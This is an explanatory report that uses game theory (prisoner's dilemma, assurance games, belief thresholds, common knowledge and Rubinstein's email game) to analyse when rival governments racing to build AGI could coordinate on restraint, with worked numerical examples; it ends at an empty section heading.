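# Higher-order beliefs and common knowledge in AI race coordination

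## When would both sides of an AI race prefer to hold back?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI that does this work far better than people. Companies in several countries are trying to build such systems, and many researchers and officials expect the first country to succeed could gain a large economic and military lead. If governments act on that expectation, the result is a race in which each side develops AI mainly to succeed before its rival and takes fewer precautions. The alternative is restraint, which means developing AI more slowly than one could, taking more precautions, or pausing, on condition that the rival does the same.

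Two rivals can race even though both would prefer mutual restraint, because neither is confident that the other will hold back. Whether they can coordinate therefore depends partly on their beliefs. A first-order belief is about the other side's aims or conduct, while a higher-order belief is about the other side's beliefs. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. But beliefs matter only if some belief about the other side would make holding back the better choice, and whether one would depends on the payoffs.

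Most of the literature treats the United States and China as the two players. Companies also race each other, and much of the reasoning below would apply to two companies, though the models mostly assume that governments steer their firms.

The argument uses two simple games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. The name comes from a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each do better by betraying the other but end up worse off than if both had kept silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this game to set out the view of those who favour racing, which it then argues against. In its version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better whether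 the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Two hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits alone, and the stag is worth more, but neither can catch it without the other. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 in the example above turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Because such a small change is enough, people who agree about most of the facts can disagree about which game the race is.

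### A model with four numbers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows where the boundary between the two games lies. In its model, each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up some of the work on reducing risk. Exactly one of the two will build AGI, so restraint makes the contest slower and safer but does not end it.

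The winner receives A. The other country receives B, which is smaller in the cases that matter but still positive, because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower side's chance drops to x, somewhere below one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or a war between great powers. The expected payoffs to one country are then:

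| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Race | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Take each column separately. In both, switching from restraint to racing raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. So the gain from racing is the same in both columns:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that races creates the shared danger c only if its rival is holding back. If the rival is already racing, the danger already exists, and a second racer does not increase it.

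When g exceeds c, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c exceeds g, each side does better by racing only if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, and both sides prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game; it is the assurance game described above.

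Some invented numbers help. Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Then g = 0.25 × 8 = 2, and everything turns on c:

| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| It restrains alone | 3 | 1 | −4 |

When c = 1, a country does better by racing, whatever the other does (7 against 6 if the other restrains, 5 against 3 if it races). When c = 3, it does better by restraining if the other restrains (6 against 5) and by racing if the other races (3 against 1). The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, and the other two are assurance games.

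In a second version of the model, countries choose a pace and keep to it through a series of rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in any given round, and both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then be stable even in the prisoner's dilemma, where g exceeds c, provided that careful development earns enough along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. For example, in the c = 1 column, if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the RAND condition implies that a side facing a restrained rival will stick to restraint when the careful pace earns it about 0.11 more per round than racing would. If AGI seems imminent, these interim returns do little to support restraint.

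### How confident must each side be?

Suppose that c exceeds g, so that restraint is worthwhile if the other side also holds back. Abraham and colleagues do not give the minimum probability of the other side holding back that would justify restraint, but their payoff table implies one. The derivation below is original to this report.

Let q be the probability that one country assigns to restraint by its rival. Racing gains it g for certain, since g is the same in both columns. Racing also costs it c, but only if the rival would have held back, which has probability q. The expected cost of racing is therefore qc, and restraint is the best choice when qc is at least g, or

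q ≥ g / c

This ratio is the belief threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will hold back at which holding back is a government's own best choice. With c = 3 it is 2/3. A government that puts the chance of restraint at 60 percent expects 4.0 from holding back and 4.2 from racing, so it races. At 80 percent, the same government with the same aims expects 5.0 from holding back and 4.6 from racing, so it holds back.

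With c = 8, the threshold falls to 2/8, or one quarter. A government that thinks its rival will probably race should still hold back if it sees at least a one-in-four chance that the rival will hold back too. The greater danger lowers the payoff to a country that restrains alone from 1 to −4, but it lowers the payoff when both race by the same amount, from 3 to −2. A government that holds back while its rival races is therefore still only 2 worse off than if it had raced too.

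A smaller prize for coming first lowers the threshold, as does fear of catastrophe. If c stays at 3 but the second mover's payoff B rises from 2 to 6, for example because the winner has made a binding commitment to share the benefits, g drops to 1 and the threshold to 1/3. If instead acceleration improves a country's chances less, so that the slower side still wins 40 percent of the time, g is 0.8 and the threshold is about 0.27.

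Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already made the general point in words in *The Manhattan Trap*. A state has reason to break an agreement if the probability that the other is cooperating falls below a critical level, and that level falls as the gap between the cooperative and competitive outcomes widens. In the RAND table, that gap is exactly c. They infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, which is right if c is large relative to g. This is much less reassuring at c = 2.1, where the critical level is above 95 percent.

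The formula also relies on the model's assumption that one racer creates all the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among those they would like to relax. If a second racer adds to the danger, restraint is easier to sustain. For example, if the cost is 3 with one racer and 4 with two, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

### Which game are the two countries playing?

Those who expect a race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, even if they don't use the term. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them before disagreeing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement near superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because the reward for breaking out of it would be too great and each side would fear that the other was about to. In a 2026 post, Hunter Ash compared AGI with nuclear weapons. A country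 can build nuclear weapons without firing them, so two countries can deter each other. According to those who fear AGI, however, building it is the same act as firing it, so the side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

The essay replies with a small model in which restraint means that nobody builds. If one side builds, it either wins or, with some probability, loses control of the system and ruins both sides. Building alone is worse than restraint once that probability exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The essay adds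 that the formula does not include how bad it is to lose the race, so fear of defeat can never turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

That is correct, but it leaves out the belief threshold, which is how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes its own best choice. At the crossing point, the government must be certain. Above it, the threshold depends heavily on how bad losing is. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 percent chance of happening, and losing is as bad as winning is good, as the essay assumes. A government then needs to be 44 percent confident that its rival will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62 percent confident. Ash's worry therefore still holds in a weaker form, because dread of coming second makes the good outcome harder to reach even though it does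 not change the game here. In the RAND model it can change the game as well, because restraint there still produces a winner and a loser.

Katzke and Futerman reach the assurance game by another route. They grant the racers' main premise, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what follows. A rival that sees such a project nearing completion has reason to attack it or steal from it. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a superpower would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it, and the very rapid progress that a decisive lead requires leaves little time to learn how to keep control. Even a controlled system would put enormous power over the country into the hands of whoever ran it. Given all that, they argue, each side would prefer that neither build, and would race only if it believed the other was going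 to. They call this a trust dilemma. (The payoff matrix that accompanies their definition seems to have two cells swapped; the definition in words is the one to follow.)

They also give an example of how much trust holding back can require. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, and regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. It will build, accepting a one-in-ten risk to human survival, because the risk from holding back is 20 percent. With these numbers, the United States holds back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China will too. They argue that the dangers of racing are large enough to lower that threshold. Katja Grace, who has argued for years that the situation is not clearly an arms race, goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse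 race* (2026), where she doubts that going fast is clearly good for the one who does it, "even selfishly".

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Both games are special cases of their model, which allows one side to be ahead. Racing is faster, but a racer that wins runs a 15 percent risk of disaster. They base that figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. They measure how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of a safe victory, and find four "worlds". In Preemption, both sides race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, each side pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

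Under their formulas, when two equal rivals compete in a winner-take-all contest and there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires, the result is Preemption if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, the result is Trust, and beyond that it is Safe Harmony. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since a side that is unsure whether sprinting would win has less reason to sprint. If one side has such a lead that it would win nine times in ten on equal terms, the result is Subversion whenever disaster is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Trust does not help in that range, because the laggard would race even against a rival it knew to be pausing. A model with two identical countries, like RAND's, cannot produce this result.

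Safe Harmony is also missing from the RAND model, because there a single racing side is enough to cause the full harm, whoever wins. Roussel and co-authors instead tie the danger to the winner's precautions, so a side that pauses and still wins averts the disaster. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and co-authors nonetheless describe the current room for a moratorium as limited.

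David Tan, a finance academic, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. His paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first released December 2025, revised May 2026) models a country's decision whether to deploy AGI or let its rival do so first. The leader pays an investment I and wins a prize V if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, leader and follower both suffer ruin D. Because D appears in both payoffs, it cancels out when a country compares them, so its size doesn't affect the choice.

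Suppose the system is safe with probability one half, I = 1, D = 10, and the follower gets no share of the prize. With a prize of 6, the leader's expected payoff is 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the follower's is −5. Both lose, but the leader loses less, so each country hurries to go first. The same holds for every prize between 2 and 12: going first is better than going second but still has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls this interval the "suicide region". If D is 20, it runs from 2 to 22. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the region larger, whereas in the RAND model a larger c makes restraint easier.

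A shared danger can deter in RAND's model but not in Tan's, because Tan's comparison has no outcome in which neither side deploys. A country that waits gets its rival's AGI and the same risk. Tan himself notes that RAND models the choice before the race begins, whereas he takes the opponent's acceleration as the default. The RAND table gives the same result in the column where the rival races. There, c appears in both cells and cancels, so racing is better by g however large c is. In terms of the belief threshold, Tan has set q to zero, so qc can never reach g.

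Whether the race is a trust dilemma or falls in the suicide region depends on whether the rival might still hold back. If it might, the size of the danger matters, and a large enough c favours restraint. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the danger is the same whatever one's own side does, so it gives no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they reply that such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does. Tan's own analysis also allows for restraint if a leader could reliably see that its rival was a long way from deployment. The leader would then no longer be under pressure to go first, and the danger would again matter to its decision.

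The two accounts may describe different stages. Early on, when each side has years of choices ahead, it is hard to see how either could be certain what the other will do. In the last months, when both are close to a working system, something like Tan's default becomes more plausible. None of the models can predict how long the early stage lasts.

The prisoner's dilemma is a separate objection, and more openness from the rival would not resolve it. If g exceeds c, a side making a single decision would not hold back even if it were certain that the other side would. Nobody has measured either quantity. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma think the prize is enormous and the chance of catastrophe modest. Those who call it an assurance game think the reverse, or think that winning is worth less than it seems. The two governments' own beliefs about these quantities are what matter for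 policy.

### What if the two governments see different dangers?

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and therefore the same perceptions of how much coming first is worth and how risky it is to accelerate. They acknowledge that real countries may hold private information or interpret the same information differently, and that this would change their choices. Real governments do not meet the assumption, because each knows its own programme better than the other's, hears from different experts, and cannot directly observe how frightened the other side is.

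One such difference can make matters worse even when both sides take the danger seriously. Tan adds a case to his model in which each rival believes its own safety work is better. The loss from ruin then no longer cancels out when a side compares going first with letting its rival go first, because it thinks ruin is more likely if the rival does. The government that fears catastrophe most therefore has the strongest reason to hurry. If each side gives itself a 60 percent chance of building a safe system and its rival a 50 percent chance, a loss of 10 from ruin adds 1 to the apparent benefit of going first, and a loss of 100 adds 10.

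The outcome also depends on what each side believes the other wants. A willing government will hold back once it is confident enough that its rival will, while a committed racer will race whatever it expects. In the worked example, a government that puts the shared cost at 8 is willing, and one that puts it at 1 is a committed racer. If Washington and Beijing both privately put it at 8 but each thinks the other puts it at 1, each will expect the other to race. Each then sees almost no chance that its rival will hold back, far below the one-in-four chance it would need to hold back itself. Both race and end up with −2, when each could have had 6. Correcting this mistake might not be enough, because a willing government also has to consider what its rival believes about it.

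## Why does it matter what each side thinks the other expects?

In the version of the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, the belief threshold is two thirds, so a willing government will hold back if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will. Suppose Washington and Beijing are both willing, and each sees a 90 percent chance that the other is willing. But Washington mistakenly thinks Beijing sees only a 50 percent chance that Washington is willing, and Beijing makes the same mistake about Washington.

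Washington then reasons that Beijing will race if it is a committed racer. If Beijing is willing, it will hold back only if it is two-thirds confident that Washington will. But a Beijing that sees an even chance of facing a committed racer can be at most 50 percent confident of that, so it will race too. Washington therefore expects Beijing to race either way, and races itself. Beijing reasons the same way. Each ends up with 3 instead of the 6 it would have received under mutual restraint, even though both governments are willing and correctly believe that the other probably is.

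Now suppose Washington thinks that Beijing's figure is 80 percent, and Beijing thinks the same of Washington's. A willing Beijing can now be confident enough to hold back. If Washington expects a willing Beijing to do so, it puts the chance of Beijing's restraint at 90 percent, and expects a payoff of 5.5 from holding back and 4.8 from racing. Restraint has become possible, although neither side has changed its aims or its opinion of the other's aims. It is still not guaranteed, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each side expected even a willing rival to race, both would race.

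A doubt one level higher can undo this. Suppose Washington still thinks Beijing sees an 80 percent chance that Washington is willing, but also thinks Beijing underestimates Washington's trust, believing that Washington sees only a 50 percent chance that Beijing is willing. Beijing would then expect even a willing Washington to race, for the reason given in the first case, and so would race itself. Washington expects this and races too.

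| Washington's beliefs (Beijing's mirror them) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Beijing is willing | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| What Washington thinks Beijing would say of Washington | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| What Washington thinks Beijing expects Washington to say of Beijing | any figure | 80% | 50% |
| Outcome | Both race | Both can hold back | Both race |

Case 2 also assumes that every further belief in the series is held at 80 percent. If any of them were below two thirds, the race would return.

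These cases are simpler than real life because each government is sure what the other believes, even when it is wrong. Suppose Washington is unsure whether Beijing, if willing to hold back, trusts it enough to do so. The chance that Beijing holds back is then the chance that it is willing multiplied by the chance that, if willing, it trusts Washington enough. If the first is 90 percent, the second must be at least 74 percent for Washington to hold back. If both are 80 percent, the product is 64 percent and Washington races, although either figure alone would have reassured it.

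How much these beliefs matter depends on the payoffs. When the shared cost is 8 and the threshold is one quarter, a government that sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is willing to hold back can still hold back itself, so none of the doubts in the table would force a race.

### The rival's aims and the rival's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), studies this problem in nuclear war. It opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

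The householder may fear that the burglar wants to kill him, or that the burglar wants only to leave but is frightened enough to shoot. In an AI race, the first fear is that the rival is a committed racer, and the second is that a willing rival will race because it expects its opponent to be one. The two fears call for different remedies. In Case 1, Washington would still race even if perfect proof that Beijing was willing raised its estimate from 90 to 100 percent. It needs evidence that Beijing trusts Washington.

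Schelling asked whether the second fear compounds, so that a small temptation to attack grows as each side allows for the other's alarm. He used an assurance game in which each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. The belief threshold in this game is one half. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war.

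He found that fear of the other side's fear either adds nothing to the original risks or makes war certain, with no gradual build-up in between. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking in this way, choosing peace is worth 0.64 and choosing to strike first is worth 0.4, so neither side chooses to attack. If one side's chance rises above 50 percent, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, strikes too. This happens whether the second side's own chance is high or zero.

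This result assumes that both players can plainly see the two underlying risks, which isn't true in the worked example. Without that assumption, Schelling explained, he would have had to specify what each player guessed about the risks, what each guessed the other guessed, and so on. In the worked example, each side sees a 10 percent chance that the other is a committed racer, well under its threshold of one third. Washington and Beijing race in Case 1 because neither reveals this estimate to the other. If both governments could see the two estimates, and could see that the other saw them too, Schelling's reasoning would lead both to hold back. He thought that two such players could settle the matter by talking, since an informal agreement not to shoot would leave neither with a reason to cheat.

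*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its analysis of how conflicts develop over time. Public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. This fits the worked example, where neither government can correct a false impression it does not know the other has.

Even when the risks are visible, they can add up over time. In another version of Schelling's game, the players take turns, and each turn carries some risk of an irrational attack. With the payoffs above, a 20 percent risk per turn adds up to a 49 percent chance of attack if the rival has three turns left, which is just tolerable. With four turns left, the chance is 59 percent, and whoever moves first attacks at once. Rivals in AI might likewise have to trust each other through many decisions over several years, and a risk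 that either would accept once could be too high over the whole period.

### How caution comes to look like ambition

Schelling took as given some chance that each side was dangerous. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how governments that want only to be safe can come to look dangerous to each other. He defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, they assume that governments put survival first and are not trying to expand. Such a government might still speed up its AI programme as insurance, and its rival would have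 trouble telling this from an attempt to win.

A state may also misjudge how it looks to others. In Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no country had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Jervis points out that this reasoning leads a state to treat any objection to its arms as proof of aggression, since a rival that knew the state was harmless would have no innocent reason to object or to build arms of its own.

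A government's estimate of its rival's willingness can depend heavily on what it thinks the rival believes about it. Suppose Washington sees a 90 percent chance that Beijing is willing, and then sees Beijing speed up. If Washington assumes that a willing Beijing would have nothing to fear and would never speed up, its estimate drops to zero. If it assumes that a willing but frightened Beijing would speed up half the time, and that a committed racer always would, its estimate drops only to 82 percent.

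In the worked example, each government underestimates how much the other trusts it. Acheson made the opposite mistake: a government that makes it overestimates how much the other trusts it, and so mistakes the other's fear for hostility. Either error can start a race between willing governments, so it would not be enough for each side to assume that the other trusts it.

Jervis also concluded from the second-order problem that a state that wants cooperation should show that it plans to cooperate and convince its rival that it expects the rival to cooperate too. During the Cuban missile crisis, when Khrushchev indicated that he was willing to withdraw his missiles, he also assured Kennedy that Moscow understood it could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no need to strike first.

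Governments sometimes do not consider that a rival might hold back. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. It compares what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and concludes that building is better on balance. As Jervis notes, it never mentions that neither might build. Tan's model of AI deployment also leaves out this outcome, but deliberately.

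A state's beliefs about the other side matter less if it can recover from being exploited, because it can then wait to see what the other side does instead of guessing in advance. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a Soviet lead in the new weapon, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union built it first. A government that expects catastrophe if a rival builds AGI first cannot wait, and has to act on its guess about what the rival will do.

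### When mistrust is right

Governments can also err by assuming that a race comes from misunderstanding and giving a rival the benefit of the doubt. Jervis himself warned that a state too alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened defender. He argued that the British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

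The political scientist Andrew Kydd gives this danger more weight in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2007, first published in 2005). He defines trust as the belief that the other side would return cooperation rather than exploit it. In his models, each side is unsure whether the other wants security or expansion, and a state that wants only security cooperates if its trust is above some minimum. That minimum serves the same function as the belief threshold.

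Earlier accounts of the security dilemma relied on errors like Acheson's to explain spirals, in which each side's hostile moves confirm the other's fears. Kydd's main addition was to show that two states that want only security can fall into a spiral even if both reason correctly from the evidence they have, because neither can be sure what the other believes. But he also found that spirals between two such states are much less common than spirals in which at least one side is expansionist. He argues that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy, but that trustworthy states can reassure each other even when mistrust is deep.

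Even with honest evidence and sound reasoning, a government that mistrusts its rival after an alarm will usually be right only if committed racers are fairly common. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government receives alarming intelligence 80 percent of the time when its rival is a committed racer and 20 percent of the time when its rival is willing to coordinate. If half of all rivals are committed racers, four in five alarms are correct. If only one rival in ten is a committed racer, fewer than a third of alarms are correct.

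Neither Kydd's models nor the Cold War can show whether committed racers are common among governments developing AI. The models' fit with Cold War history is weak evidence that they are right, because with suitable assumptions about beliefs and preferences they can produce almost any pattern of behaviour. They do give a good reason not to treat every spiral as a misunderstanding. If Beijing or Washington is a committed racer, correcting the other government's second-order beliefs will not help, and might persuade that government to hold back alone.

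### How far do leaders reason?

A president or party leader may seem unlikely to work out what a rival thinks he thinks. Schelling shared some of this doubt. He noted that each further step needs a new estimate, so a player can go only as far as his time and "intellectual stamina" allow.

People also coordinate without working through many levels of expectations about expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) discusses Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. To be sure of going to the right floor, the husband needs to know what his wife expects of him, what she thinks he expects of her, and so on. In practice, both may head for a place that seems obvious, such as the coffee bar if they both love cappuccino.

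Laboratory experiments suggest that most people reason only a step or two about what others expect. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, picks 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way picks 22. If everyone continued this reasoning without end, and expected the others to do so, all would pick 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran this experiment in the 1990s, first-round choices averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later found that an average of about one and a half steps fitted behaviour in many games.

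A player who picks 22 is acting on a belief about what the other players believe. The failure in Case 1 requires only this level of reasoning. Washington has to ask what kind of government it faces in Beijing and whether Beijing trusts Washington. Officials ask the second question whenever they wonder whether the other side thinks they are racing. Acheson answered a similar question badly before the Senate.

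The objection is stronger against Case 3, which depends on a third-order belief that many leaders may never form. A leader who stops at the second level would not notice the doubt that causes the race there, and could hold back. In Case 1, two leaders who stopped at the first level would get 6 each, while more sophisticated leaders get 3. Each would see a 90 percent chance that the other was willing, assume that a willing rival would hold back, and hold back too.

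It would be risky to count on this. The experiments mostly involve people playing for small sums, while governments employ staff to study what their rivals believe and give them months to do it. Fear can also spread with very little reasoning. In the last part of his burglar example, Schelling imagined two people who shoot from nervousness. Each sees that the other is nervous, which makes him more nervous and more likely to shoot. This produces the gradual build-up that Schelling could not get from calculating players. He thought something similar could happen in a body that decides by vote, if its members differ in how much danger they will tolerate and chance affects who turns up. A majority for attacking first would become more likely as an attack by the other side seemed more likely.

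## What is common knowledge, and how much of it is enough?

In Case 2 of the worked example, Washington and Beijing could hold back only because every belief in an endless series was strong enough. No government could check such a series one belief at a time. Yet people who face similar problems coordinate every day, partly because a single event can establish the whole series at once.

### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

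Something is shared knowledge when everyone knows it, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who all arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge: everyone now knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on. If the students would like to go for coffee but nobody wants to be the only one missing from class, the remark lets them go.

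The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in his book *Convention* (1969). Common knowledge rests on some state of affairs, here the remark made in front of the class. Everyone must have reason to believe that the remark was made. The remark must also give everyone reason to think that the others have reason to believe this, and it must indicate to everyone that the instructor will be late. If the students also trust each other to reason in the same way, each can work out as many levels as she likes. Lewis's account concerns what people have reason to believe, so nobody has to hold infinitely many thoughts.

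Robert Aumann's definition (1976) is easier to apply in a formal model. It uses a list of possible situations and, for each person, a record of which ones that person cannot tell apart. A chain starts at the actual situation, moves to any situation that one person cannot rule out, then to any that the other person could not rule out from there, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that such a chain can reach. Suppose Ann and Ben each learned from a private email that the instructor will be late. Ann cannot rule out that Ben got no email, and without an email Ben could not rule out that the instructor will be on time. Two steps lead to a situation in which the fact is false, so it isn't common knowledge, although both of them know it.

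### Why confirmations do not add up to common knowledge

An old puzzle shows how much an announcement can add to what everyone already knows. In the encyclopedia's version, some friends have eaten barbecued ribs and cannot see their own faces. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carol have sauce on theirs. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone could already see, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy person has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first two rings, and at the third all three reach for their napkins.

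If only Carol were messy, she would see no other messy face and would wipe her own at the first ring. If Beth and Carol were messy, each would wait to see whether the other moved at the first ring and, when she did not, would realise that she was messy too. With all three messy, the same reasoning takes one more ring. Before the announcement, everyone knew that somebody was messy and knew that everyone else knew it. But Ann could not be sure that Beth was sure that Carol knew. The announcement removed that doubt, and the doubts in every longer chain of this kind, so the reasoning could start.

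People can also try to fill the gaps one at a time. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) describe two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, climbing a mountain by different routes. They have split the equipment for a night at the top between their backpacks, so they must end up in the same place. They have agreed to go back down to a hut if the weather turns bad. Both see a thunderstorm coming. Bertram texts Agnes to suggest the hut, but the network is unreliable, so he asks her to confirm. She does, then wonders whether her confirmation arrived.

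Each message that gets through adds a level of knowledge, but no number of messages is enough to guarantee that they meet. Suppose five were the fewest that would be enough. Whoever sends the fifth message cannot tell whether it arrived, so for all the sender knows, only four may have got through. Four are not enough, so the sender cannot safely go to the hut, which means five are not enough either. The same argument rules out every other number.

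If Agnes and Bertram had watched the storm side by side, they would have needed no messages. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes what two people know in such a case with a self-referential sentence: both know about the event, "and all this is something they both know." For a conspicuous event to create common knowledge, the witnesses must be able to see each other watching it. If the residents of an apartment building all peer through cracks in their drapes and see someone vandalise the courtyard, each knows about it, but none knows who else was looking. This is why the political scientist Michael Chwe sees public rituals as a way of creating common knowledge.

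### The electronic mail game

The hikers wanted a guarantee, but governments have to accept some risk. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, the small risk that remains after ten confirmations is still enough to prevent coordination.

Two players each choose A or B. Usually A is the right choice for both, but in an unusual state, which occurs less than half the time, they would do better if both chose B. Rubinstein called the prize for choosing correctly together M and the loss from choosing B alone L, and assumed that L is larger than M. With M = 1 and L = 2, one player's payoffs are:

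| Player's choice | Usual state, other picks A | Usual state, other picks B | Unusual state, other picks A | Unusual state, other picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In the unusual state, a player who picks B instead of A gains 1 if the other also picks B and loses 2 if the other picks A. These differences are the same as those between restraint and racing in the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, so the belief threshold is again two thirds.

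Only the first player can see which state they are in. If they are in the unusual state, her computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically confirms it. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with a small probability, say 10 percent, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and chooses an action.

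The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If the first player's screen shows 0, she knows they are in the usual state. A is never worse than B there, so she picks A.
2. If the second player's screen shows 0, he received nothing. Either they are in the usual state or the network lost the first message. If the unusual state occurs 20 percent of the time, the chance that they are in the usual state is about 98 percent. The first player would then pick A, so he picks A too.
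3. If the first player's screen shows 1, she knows they are in the unusual state, but she has had no confirmation. Either the network lost her message (10 percent) or it delivered her message and lost the reply (90 percent of 10 percent, or 9 percent). The chance that it lost her message is therefore 10/19, or about 53 percent. In that case the second player's screen shows 0 and he picks A. The chance that he picks B is at most 47 percent, well below two thirds, so she picks A.
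4. If the second player's screen shows 1, he received her message and replied, but heard nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 53 percent chance that the network lost his reply, which would leave her in the position just described. He picks A.

The same step applies at 2, 3 and every higher number. After fifty messages, both players know the state is the unusual one, and each knows the other knows it, to dozens of levels. Both still pick A and get nothing, when each could have had 1. A more reliable network does not help, because even if it loses only one message in a thousand, a player waiting for a reply must still think it slightly more likely than not that the network lost their own last message. But if the network never lost a message, and both players knew this, they could safely pick B.

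The proof depends on the payoffs, however. If M were 6 and L were 2, choosing B would have the same advantage and disadvantage as restraint does when the shared cost is 8, and the belief threshold would be one quarter. A 47 percent chance that the other player picks B would then be more than enough. The first player could pick B whenever she saw the unusual state, and the second could pick B whenever he received a message. They would fail only if the network lost the first message, and further confirmations would add nothing. The collapse Rubinstein described therefore threatens governments whose belief threshold is above one half. Governments that fear catastrophe enough to have a low threshold may need only one reasonably reliable message.

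### Common p-belief

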